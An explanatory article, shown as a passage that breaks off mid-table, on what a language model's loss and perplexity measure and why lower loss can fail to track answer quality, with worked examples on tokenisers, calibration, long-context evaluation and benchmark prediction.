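# When a language model's loss is a poor guide to its usefulness

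## What does a loss measure, and what do users want from a model?

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts a piece of text, and a lower loss means a better prediction. Developers watch loss while they train a model, and researchers use it to compare finished ones. Some services that run several models also estimate loss in advance to decide which model should answer a request. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that rival developers should compare their models by loss and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

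People who use a model rarely see its loss. They want code that runs, a sound reading of a contract, or a letter they can send. Loss is related to all of these, often closely, but it measures how well the model predicts text.

### Scoring a text by hand

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To score an existing text, a program gives the model the true text up to each position and looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows.

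The scorer then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, a token with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm. Dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts nats to bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$. A model that spread its probability evenly over 12 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 12. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that charts of "log-perplexity", such as the one OpenAI published, show the loss itself.

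Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) lists probabilities from GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, for a made-up news story about a herd of unicorns. The story ends with "the unicorns spoke perfect English", which the tokeniser splits into seven tokens, including the full stop.

| Token | Probability | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 44.2% | 0.82 |
| unic | 31.0% | 1.17 |
| orns | 99.7% | 0.00 |
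| spoke | 0.011% | 9.15 |
| perfect | 0.52% | 5.26 |
| English | 66.3% | 0.41 |
| . | 39.7% | 0.92 |

The total is about 17.7 nats, so the loss is 17.7 / 7 ≈ 2.53 nats per token and the perplexity is about 12.6. "Spoke" and "perfect" account for 14.4 of the 17.7 nats. The second half of "unicorns" adds almost nothing to the total because it is easy to predict from the first half.

The total loss is also roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store the text using the model's probabilities. For the seven tokens above, that is 25.6 bits, compared with 288 bits for the same 36 characters in a plain file. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain this equivalence and its limit in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Text is partly unpredictable, and no compressor can on average use fewer bits than the true probabilities allow. Even a perfect predictor would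 therefore have a loss above zero.

A loss is also always measured on some particular text, and a loss figure means very little unless that text is named. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it in subject. It warns that such gaps can come from how collectors processed the files rather than from anything the papers' writers wrote.

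### Models that cut text differently

Averaging over tokens causes trouble as soon as two models use different tokenisers, because the two averages then have different denominators. Take a text of 1,000 bytes (a byte is one character of plain English) and two models:

| | Tokens | Nats per token | Perplexity | Total nats | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 500 | 0.72 |
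| Model B | 200 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 460 | 0.66 |

A looks clearly better on loss per token or perplexity, but B gave the whole text a higher probability and would compress it into fewer bits. B's tokens are longer, averaging five bytes to A's four, so each one is harder to predict but there are fewer of them. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenisers, calls token-level perplexity biased against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences.

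The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text and is the same for every model. Bits per byte does this. With $n$ tokens, $B$ bytes and loss $L$ in nats per token, the formula, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n}{B} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

For model A that is (250 / 1,000) × (2.0 / 0.693) ≈ 0.72. Comparing models this way requires testing them on the same raw text. Raschka adds that they should have the same amount of preceding text, since more context makes the next token easier to predict.

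Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokeniser, although many papers call it "tokeniser-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the claim on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, such a model has a loss of exactly $\ln V$ per token, so the smallest vocabulary gets the best per-token score. In bits per byte, vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text. Tokeniser builders derive the vocabulary from real text, so common strings become single tokens, which makes them more probable even before the network is trained. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept bits per byte as a measure of which model and tokeniser together encode a text in fewer bits. In the example, B with its tokeniser predicts the text better than A with its own, but this doesn't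 show how much of the advantage comes from B's network. The simplest way to find out is to give both models the same vocabulary, as Magnusson and colleagues prefer.

### Why developers rely on it

Measuring a model's loss doesn't require anyone to write questions or judge replies. The text itself supplies the correct next token at each position, and one pass of the model over the text yields all the probabilities. Fresh text is also easy to find. Huang and colleagues scored models on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers to lower the chance that the text was in the models' training data.

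Developers also use the loss to train the model. In pretraining, the long first stage, they adjust a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss on an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards, by fine-tuning on examples and by reinforcement learning, to make the model follow instructions and solve tasks. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published describe base models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, but still calls it an excellent research tool, in part because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

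Loss also changes more smoothly than accuracy. Suppose that during training the probability of the right answer to a question rises from 1% to 10%, while a wrong answer stays on top at 40%. Accuracy, which counts only whether the top answer is right, is zero before and after, but the loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 2.3 nats. Loss on the correct answers alone is called task loss, to distinguish it from loss on general text, and it can improve long before a model gets any answers right. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this by comparing bits per byte on the correct answers with each benchmark's ordinary score. On 90% of the benchmarks, bits per byte was a more reliable guide to whether decisions made using 150-million-parameter models would hold at 1 billion parameters. On 73%, it gave better forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest on tasks that small models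 cannot do at all, where the ordinary score is uninformative.

### Truthful probabilities and costly mistakes

The logarithm in the formula rewards a forecaster for stating the probabilities she believes. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a client pays her in proportion to the probability she stated for whatever happens. If she states $p$ for rain, she expects $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1$, so she earns the most by claiming to be certain. If the client pays by the logarithm of that probability instead, she expects $0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at exactly $p = 0.7$. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when an honest report, and only an honest report, earns the best expected score. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and the loss that developers use in training is the same rule with the sign reversed, as *Incentivizing honest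 performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes. The rule also penalizes overconfidence heavily. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) observes that a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives a score of minus infinity.

Low loss is evidence that a model's probabilities are good, but they are probabilities of what a text will say. If four in five writers repeat a myth, the prediction with the lowest loss on their writing gives the myth a probability of 80%.

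Good probabilities are not enough to decide what to do, however, because the decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose a forager asks whether a mushroom is edible, a model puts 95% on "edible", and 95% of the mushrooms that fit her description are. If a meal has a value of 1 to her and a poisoning has a value of −1,000, eating has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49. She should eat the mushroom only if the probability that it is edible exceeds about 99.9%. For someone who only wants a caption for a photograph, 95% is plenty. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) introduces scoring rules through a similar situation, in which experts supply honest probabilities and someone else makes the high-stakes decision. The loss does not take the stakes into account. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls the logarithmic rule "local" because it depends only on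 the probability given to what actually occurred. A token to which the model gave 5% adds 3.0 nats to the total, whether it is a comma or the first digit of a drug dose.

### From text to task to user

A model's loss is two steps removed from its usefulness to a person. The first step is from predicting text to succeeding at a task, such as writing code that passes its tests or choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The second is from succeeding at the task to user value, meaning what an answer is worth to the person who asked once she has paid for it, waited for it and checked it.

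Loss depends on how a correct answer is worded, but task success does not. Suppose two models each give 80% probability to the correct result of a sum, but one puts 60% on "12" and 20% on "twelve", and the other reverses these figures. A teacher marking the sum would see no difference between them. If the reference text reads "12", the loss is 0.5 nats for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can ignore wording and still be strictly proper over exact wordings, as log loss is. A strictly proper score gives its best expected value only to the true probabilities. If the first model's probabilities are the true ones, such a score must therefore rank it above the second, while a score based only on results must rank them equal.

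Task success is also an imperfect measure of value to the user. A programmer may get a function that passes every test but is so tangled that reading it takes her longer than writing her own would have. A benchmark would count the function as correct, even though she would have been better off without it.

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. Loss is a proxy for task success, which is itself a proxy for user value. Loss can therefore be a poor proxy for user value even when both of these relationships are fairly strong. If loss correlates with task success at a strength of 0.7, and task success with user value at 0.7, the correlation between loss and user value could be anything from roughly zero to one. In practice it may well be near the upper end. Raschka calls log-perplexity a prediction metric, not a measure of task success, but finds it "fascinating"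 how well it still tracks the performance that people perceive in real use. However, only measurement can show how strong the correlation is, and the answer may change with the use.

Judging a training run is the least demanding of these uses. A developer compares a model with its own earlier versions, on the same text and with the same tokeniser, so most of what could mislead stays fixed. Comparing different models is harder, since they may differ in tokeniser, training data and post-training all at once. Choosing between them by loss also invites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. Routing, in which a system called a router decides which of several models should answer each request, is the most demanding use. To avoid running all the models, the router has to choose beforehand, from an estimate of the loss each would have. That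 estimate has to be good for each single request, because the person who asked will see an error that an average over thousands of texts would hide.

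## How can a model with lower loss give worse answers?

A model with lower loss than another can still give worse answers. It may be wrong more often but have better-calibrated confidence, or it may predict a thousand unimportant tokens slightly better and the five that decide whether an answer is right much worse. Loss is also measured on text that somebody else wrote, while users read what the model writes. Simple arithmetic shows that each of these can produce a mismatch between loss and answer quality, but the evidence on how often this happens in real models is much better for some cases than for others.

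### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is equally confident every time. It gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$, and a fraction $a$ of its chosen answers are right. A right answer adds $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ to the loss. When the choice is wrong, the correct answer had only the leftover probability $\gamma$, which adds $-\ln\gamma$. The average is

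$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

| Accuracy | Confidence | Nats when right | Nats when wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The model with 80% accuracy has a lower loss than the model with 90% accuracy, which is nearly certain of every answer. Almost all of the second model's loss comes from the 10% of questions it gets wrong. At that level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 92.8% to match the first model's loss. Too little confidence also raises the loss, as the third row shows.

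A natural reply, shown in the last row, is that the overconfident model is better than its loss suggests, and that its probabilities can be corrected after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. A power of 0.32 turns 99.9% and 0.1% into about 90% and 10%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and the more accurate model now has the lower loss.

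*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method by splitting the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The overconfident model's loss of 0.692 nats consists of 0.367 calibration error and 0.325 refinement error. In an image classifier they tracked through training, the two errors were lowest at different times, and the version with the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend choosing the version with the lowest loss after recalibration. They note that models pretrained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated and tend to lose that calibration during fine-tuning, so the problem is probably milder for base models.

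Veličković and colleagues conclude that perplexity is "inherently skewed" towards less confident predictors. That seems too strong. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to its answers but is wrong one time in ten has bad probabilities, and anyone using them to decide whether to eat a mushroom would be safer with a model that assigns 80% and is right 80% of the time. Ranking models by perplexity misleads people who take the top answer without looking at its probability, as most chatbot users do.

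Recalibration also requires questions with known answers that resemble the ones the model will face. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps and tested the copies on new strings. On strings of familiar length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was +0.31, so copies with lower loss tended to be slightly less accurate. The copy with the best accuracy on these long strings was among the most confident and had one of the worst losses on them. A temperature fitted on 16-bit strings may therefore not suit 128-bit ones. This was one small model on a task known to be hard for transformers, so the result shows that the relationship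 can reverse on unfamiliar inputs, but gives little idea of how often it does.

### Five tokens in a thousand

Averaging causes a different problem that would remain even if every probability were well calibrated. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and five of them, such as a sign in an equation or the name of a drug, decide whether it is correct. Model A gives each of the five a probability of 90%, and model B gives each 30%. On each of the other 995 tokens, B's loss is 0.01 nats lower, which means B gives the token about 1% more probability than A does (50.5% where A gives 50%).

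| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nats on the five deciding tokens | 0.53 | 6.02 |
| Nats on the other 995, compared with A | 0 | −9.95 |
| Total nats, compared with A | 0 | −4.46 |
| Chance of getting all five right | 59% | 0.2% |

B's loss is about 0.0045 nats per token lower than A's, but B is almost useless. The last row treats the five tokens as independent. Any advantage above 0.0055 nats on the ordinary tokens would have given B the lower loss.

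The example is contrived, since training that improves the ordinary tokens usually improves the deciding ones as well. But even then, an average can make a large practical difference look tiny. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete if each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the whole task. The model succeeds half of the time on tasks of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. If each step were a single token, this tenfold increase in task length would correspond to a fall of 0.009 nats in the loss.

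Veličković and colleagues prove that a wrong answer can also have an almost perfect loss. Their task is to copy a string of bits. Suppose a model correctly copies some endless pattern at every length, always giving the right bit a probability clearly above one half. The proof uses a result from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) that, in a broad class of transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the input hardly changes the output probabilities if the last symbol stays the same. Flipping one bit in a string of $N$ changes only a fraction $1/N$, so when $N$ is large enough, the model responds to the altered string as if it were the original and gets the flipped bit wrong.

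The loss on the other $N-1$ bits is about the same as before. If the model gave the correct value of the flipped bit a probability of 1 in 10,000, the mistake adds 9.2 nats, which is only 0.009 nats per bit in a string of 1,000 bits. As the string gets longer, the loss per bit on the failed copy approaches the loss per bit on the successful one. If the model is certain of the original pattern, both approach zero.

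Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They compared copying a row of 0s with copying a row of 0s that ends in a 1. As the rows grew towards 1,000 bits, the probability the model gave the final 1 fell sharply, while the gap between the losses on the two tasks narrowed. The curves were noisy, partly because the model tends to miscount and predict the end of the row too early.

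The theorem covers models whose position encodings, the vectors that mark where each token stands, stay within a fixed bound, as most encodings in common use do. *Continuity and Isolation* leaves open what happens when a model writes out a chain of reasoning that grows with the input. The proof also shows only that such strings exist, not how common they are. How much a single error matters depends on the task, since one wrong bit in a thousand would ruin an encryption key, but one wrong letter in a thousand would hardly matter in an essay.

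### Long documents and LongPPL

Long documents are the clearest practical case of misleading averages. Developers used to cite low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model could use everything in them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models built for long inputs and found that their perplexities did not match their results on most tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries. Llama 2, which Meta built for much shorter inputs, had about the same perplexity as the long-input models. The paper's explanation is that perplexity mostly reflects how well a model uses nearby words.

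Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, using a task in which a model must find a number in a long list. Loss on the number's tokens tracked accuracy closely. Loss on the rest of the reply ("the content of line such-and-such is") had almost no relation to accuracy, because a model can write those words without using the list.

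Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. A strong model scores each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it passes two tests:

- The full document raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable.
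- With the full document, its probability is above about 13.5%. This excludes tokens that are hard to predict whatever the model has read.

LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of the tokens gained more than 2 nats from the full document. Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 of these reports and compared them with scores on three sets of long-document tasks. A good measure would have a correlation near −1 with those scores.

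| Task set | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

So the logarithm was not at fault here. The same formula, applied to the right tokens, gave a good ranking.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokeniser, varying only details of architecture. After the same extra training on long texts, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on a set of long-document tasks. Loss at the end of pretraining explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-text training explained 6%. LongPPL agreed closely with the task scores. However, the models did about equally well on short texts, so their losses differed little.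 A more varied set of models might have shown a stronger link between loss and task scores.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track comprehension across different models. According to the survey, later work re-established perplexity as a useful indicator. One of those later studies, by Lu and colleagues, compared ways of extending the same base model. This suggests that ordinary perplexity may still be adequate for comparing versions of one model.

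LongPPL is already used to plan training runs. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula that predicts LongPPL from a model's size and the amount of training on short and long texts. The formula had an average error below 2% on models larger than those it was fitted to. Scores on RULER also kept improving as long-text training continued.

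LongPPL is only a limited fix. It needs a capable second model to pick the key tokens, since Fang and colleagues found that it stopped distinguishing models when each picked its own. The score is also noisy when it averages over few tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high. And the tokens that depend on distant text are not the ones that matter most in every task. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of short reasoning, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with their effectiveness, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62.

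Developers can apply the same idea during training. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on long books, they gave more weight to tokens that distant text makes easier to predict. In the best case, the model's accuracy at finding a line in a long list was 46%, compared with 24% under the ordinary loss.

### Averages over questions

Averaging loss over many questions can hide as much as averaging it over tokens. Suppose a programmer has tests that recognise a correct program, so she can ask a model for many attempts and keep one that passes. Model P produces a correct program 5% of the time on every problem. Model Q does so 90% of the time on four problems in five, and 0.01% of the time on the fifth. The average loss on producing a correct program is 1.9 nats for Q and 3.0 for P. With one attempt per problem, Q solves 72% of the problems and P solves 5%. With a hundred attempts, P solves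 99% and Q only 80%, so P is more useful to a programmer who can make that many attempts, despite its higher loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure for the second programmer. If $\pi$ is the true distribution of good answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and $\hat\pi$ is the model's, the coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

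The coverage profile is the share of answers to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. Lower is better, because these are roughly the answers that $N$ attempts are likely to miss. The model's loss, minus the part that even a perfect predictor would have, is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile instead measures the bad tail of that distribution, where the ratio is at least $N$.

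In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that this excess loss fell throughout training while coverage at times got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better guide to how often at least one of $N$ attempts succeeded. Nobody can compute coverage exactly for ordinary text, because the true distribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead compared saved versions of the model in a tournament that estimates which has better coverage. The version selected this way was better than the one with the lowest excess loss.

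### Fluent scores and poor samples

Even a model that mostly writes nonsense can have a low loss. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a short argument, which they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model $p$ and a terrible one $q$ that produces random noise. Combine them into a model that uses $p$ for 1% of its samples and $q$ for the other 99%. The probability of any text $x$ under the combination is

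$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x) \ge 0.01\,p(x)$$

because $q(x)$ cannot be negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \le -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$$

The combination therefore loses at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats in total, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.05. Over ten tokens, it would be 0.46 nats per token, which would be easy to notice, so the argument matters mainly for long outputs.

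A model with high loss can also produce good text. A model that has memorised a library of good texts and can only recite them will produce excellent samples, but its loss on new text will be very high because it assigns almost no probability to anything outside that library.

Theis and colleagues point out that the noisy combination may still work well when given an input. Suppose $q$ picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens and the text opens with a token to which $p$ gave 10%. That token is 5,000 times as likely under $p$ as under $q$, so seeing it raises the weight on $p$ from 1% to about 98%. A user who types a sensible question would almost never see the noise.

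That does not help if the bad component handles questions as well as the good one and goes wrong only in its answers. The question then gives no clue about which component is answering, and 99 answers in 100 are bad. Real models are far less extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to milder faults. If a model behaves well in a share $w$ of its answers, the rest add at most $-\ln w$ nats to the loss on a good reference answer. Spoiling half of its answers could raise a model's loss by as little as 0.7 nats per answer, or 0.0007 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

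Changing how the program picks tokens can sometimes fix this. In the example with uniform noise, each noise token has a probability of about 0.002%, while the good component's most probable first token has about 0.1%. A program that always picked the most probable token would avoid the noise from the first step, and the loss would stay the same. But the most probable text isn't always the best. Holtzman and colleagues (2019), cited by Veličković and colleagues, got better writing by discarding the least probable tokens and sampling at random from the rest than by searching for the most probable continuation.

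The more general fix is to judge samples directly. Having a second model compute the samples' perplexity automates this but brings back much of the problem. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares two models that write by refining a whole passage over several steps. Under two separate scoring models, one of them had better perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. In one comparison, a 4.6-fold advantage came with no gain in judged quality. The model with better perplexity often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, and repeated text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

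A perplexity check can also miss factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies models fine-tuned with a method that limits how much they can reveal about their training data. These models often wrote text with lower perplexity than an ordinary fine-tuned model did, but their text was less factually accurate on average.

### One reference answer among many good ones

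A scorer needs a reference text, but most requests have many good answers that nobody wrote down. The earlier sum had only two, "12" and "twelve". Suppose three models answer a question that has 100 equally good phrasings of the right answer. Each model spreads any probability not shown in the table evenly over the remaining good phrasings.

| Model's probabilities | Good answers | Loss if phrasing 1 is the reference | Mean loss over all 100 references |
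|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on each good phrasing | 100% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% on phrasing 1, 49.5% on a wrong answer | 50.5% | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| 99% on phrasing 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 9.1 |

(Losses here are in nats for the whole answer.) With phrasing 1 as the only reference, the model that is wrong half of the time has a much lower loss than the one that is always right but varies its wording. Collecting references from many writers corrects this, and the half-wrong model then has the highest loss. But the model that always gives the same good answer now has a loss almost as high, even though a user who asks once would be equally happy with it and with the varied model. Theis and colleagues make the same distinction for images, noting that a compression program must allow for every plausible image, while someone repairing a damaged photograph may need only one.

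Adding more reference answers therefore helps only in part. When answers are short, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, a scorer can list the acceptable forms and add up their probabilities. An essay or a program has too many acceptable forms to list, so the practical solution is to let the model answer and then check the result, by running the program's tests or asking a competent judge.

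### Mistakes in the model's own output

Loss on a reference text also leaves out the effect of a model's earlier mistakes, because the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with actual use, where a model continues from its own earlier tokens and often only the final answer matters. If it makes an error in the third line of a calculation, every later line builds on that error. When the same model is scored on a reference solution, it predicts the fourth line from the correct third line, even if it predicted the third line badly.

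Language models are trained to continue real text, but when generating they continue their own output. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) find that this mismatch lets errors accumulate, which lowers the quality of the generated text, and that perplexity does not capture the accumulation. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show theoretically that when no model of the chosen type can match the data exactly, training on next-token loss may produce a model that falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They also prove that every next-token objective has this problem to some degree, although other methods could in principle avoid it.

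Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written themselves. With a fully correct record, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the researchers put more errors into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the larger models. A test that uses only correct text, as loss does, would have shown hardly anything wrong with the large models.

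The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations, or that the models may have benefited from working out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in the context. Since many current models reason in this way, the gap between how models perform on given text and on their own output may now be narrower than the older studies suggest. Even so, a test of how well a model recovers from its own mistakes has to let the model generate its own output.

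## How well does loss predict what a base model can do?

Loss predicts a base model's average benchmark score well, especially among models trained on the same data. It is much less reliable for a single task, or for comparing models trained on very different text. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the base models themselves, often with a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Lower loss, higher scores

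In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models from many developers. They measured each model's loss, in bits per character, on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on a straight line. Average scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points, so two models with the same loss could easily have average scores 4 points apart.

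This worked because the text suited the tasks. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on general web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62. Knowledge scores and loss on Python code had a correlation of −0.83. Huang and colleagues also had models solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, which takes skill in both mathematics and coding. Those scores had a correlation of −0.73 with loss on code alone, −0.79 with loss on mathematics papers alone, and −0.93 with loss on a mixture of the two.

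The researchers left three Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because the models predicted the benchmark questions suspiciously well and had probably seen some of them in training. These models scored higher than the fitted line would predict from their loss. When a model has seen benchmark questions in training, its loss on fresh text may be a better guide to its ability than its benchmark score.

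Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used the same kind of correlation to choose training data. For each of tens of thousands of websites, they measured how closely the ranking of 90 public models by loss on the site's pages matched their ranking on a benchmark. They kept the sites with the strongest match, trained a simple classifier to recognise similar pages, and trained new models on the pages it selected.

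The new models, with 160 million parameters, beat those trained on data from a standard automatic method on all eight benchmarks and roughly matched those trained with the best hand-designed filter. Later preregistered experiments used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and averaged results over 22 benchmarks. The method beat the hand-designed filter when both started from a lightly processed pool of text, and performed about as well when the pool was already heavily filtered. Selecting text by these correlations made new models better. That is stronger evidence that loss on the right text reflects useful learning than a correlation among public models alone, which could simply mean that large, expensive models are better at everything.

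### Equal loss, equal scores

Huang and colleagues compared models that differed in almost everything. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, instead trained more than 30 models with the same training data, tokeniser and architecture. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and much shorter training runs.

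On 12 tasks in English and Chinese, models of all sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored as well as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. For the three larger models, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.95 or stronger on ten of the tasks. It was weaker on the other two, which are collections of exam questions: MMLU (−0.80) and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval (−0.83).

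On those two tasks, as well as GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and its Chinese translation, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Below that threshold, scores rose steadily. The 2.2 figure is specific to this training text and tokeniser, so other developers could not use it to tell whether their own models had passed the threshold.

Later work tested which of the fixed conditions mattered. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected more than 6,000 saved models and compared their loss on general text with their task loss, the loss on correct answers alone. The relationship followed a curve of the form

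$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

Here the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants to fit. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot, while changing the tokeniser or replacing a transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, shifted it slightly. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

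So the finding of Du and colleagues extends to models with different architectures, as long as they learn from the same data. However, some public models did not fit the curve despite having the same data and architecture, possibly because they differed in how they share parameters between input and output. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested short tasks, whereas in the experiment by Bertsch and colleagues on long documents, architecture alone made a large difference to scores while the losses stayed close together.

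### Lower loss, worse results

Loss fails most clearly as a predictor of ability when models are trained on different data. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained seven Korean models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on a different source of text. The models shared a vocabulary, and the researchers measured their perplexity on the same mixture of all seven sources. They then gave the models tasks with worked examples in the prompt. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, where always giving the more common answer scores 50.4%. Another was to answer questions about a passage, scored by exact match.

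| Training text | Perplexity | Film reviews | Questions on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| Community sites | 171 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
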